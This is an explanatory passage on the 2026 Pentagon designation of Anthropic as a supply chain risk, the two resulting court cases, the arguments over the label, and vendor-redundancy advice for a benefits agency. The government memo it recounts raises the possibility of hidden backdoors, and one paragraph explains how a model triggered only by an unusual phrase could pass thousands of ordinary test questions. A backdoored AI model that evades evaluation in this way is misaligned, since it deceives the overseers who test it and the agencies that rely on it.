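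Anthropic refused the department's final terms on February 26, 2026. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The department issued the formal determination on March 3.

Civilian agencies acted within days. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude for Government. On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize a Claude model, explaining that its use was "strictly prohibited". The denial followed from the president's order and did not require an assessor to find a fault in the model's security or answers.

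### Two courts and two laws

The department relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | September 25, 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
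| Main conclusion | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech | Hegseth acted within his legal authority |

The government's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

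Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and cannot see the department's prompts. The California court found nothing in the record to explain why the department's own tests would miss hidden biases. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it argued mainly that it did not trust the company. The court doubted that this distrust was genuine, because Michael had told Anthropic "we are very close here" in contract talks the day after the designation.

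The appeals court gave more weight to the department's judgment. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, citing the risk of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. In September, the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

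### The arguments over the designation

Supporters of the designation say that military decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the appeal, argued that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander who plans around a model needs to know that it will be available, and the military depends on the vendor to train every replacement.

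Testing cannot fully rule out hidden behavior either. If a model misbehaved only when a prompt contained one unusual phrase, evaluators could ask thousands of ordinary questions without triggering it. But that is true of every vendor's model, so it does not explain why the department should exclude Anthropic's. The government's case therefore depends on whether Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations was a good reason to distrust the company.

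Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the department could simply have declined to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would have ended the disagreement over terms without labeling the company a security threat. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

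Others objected to how the majority read the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned that contractors could no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

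The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

If the benefits agency had built version 1 on Claude, it could have lost the service in February 2026 even if the model had answered all 300 test questions correctly. It could also lose another vendor's model after a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a change of administration. The agency can prepare by testing a second company's model on the same questions whenever it retests the first, and by keeping its search software compatible with both. Caseworkers would then have an alternative whose error rate the agency already knew.
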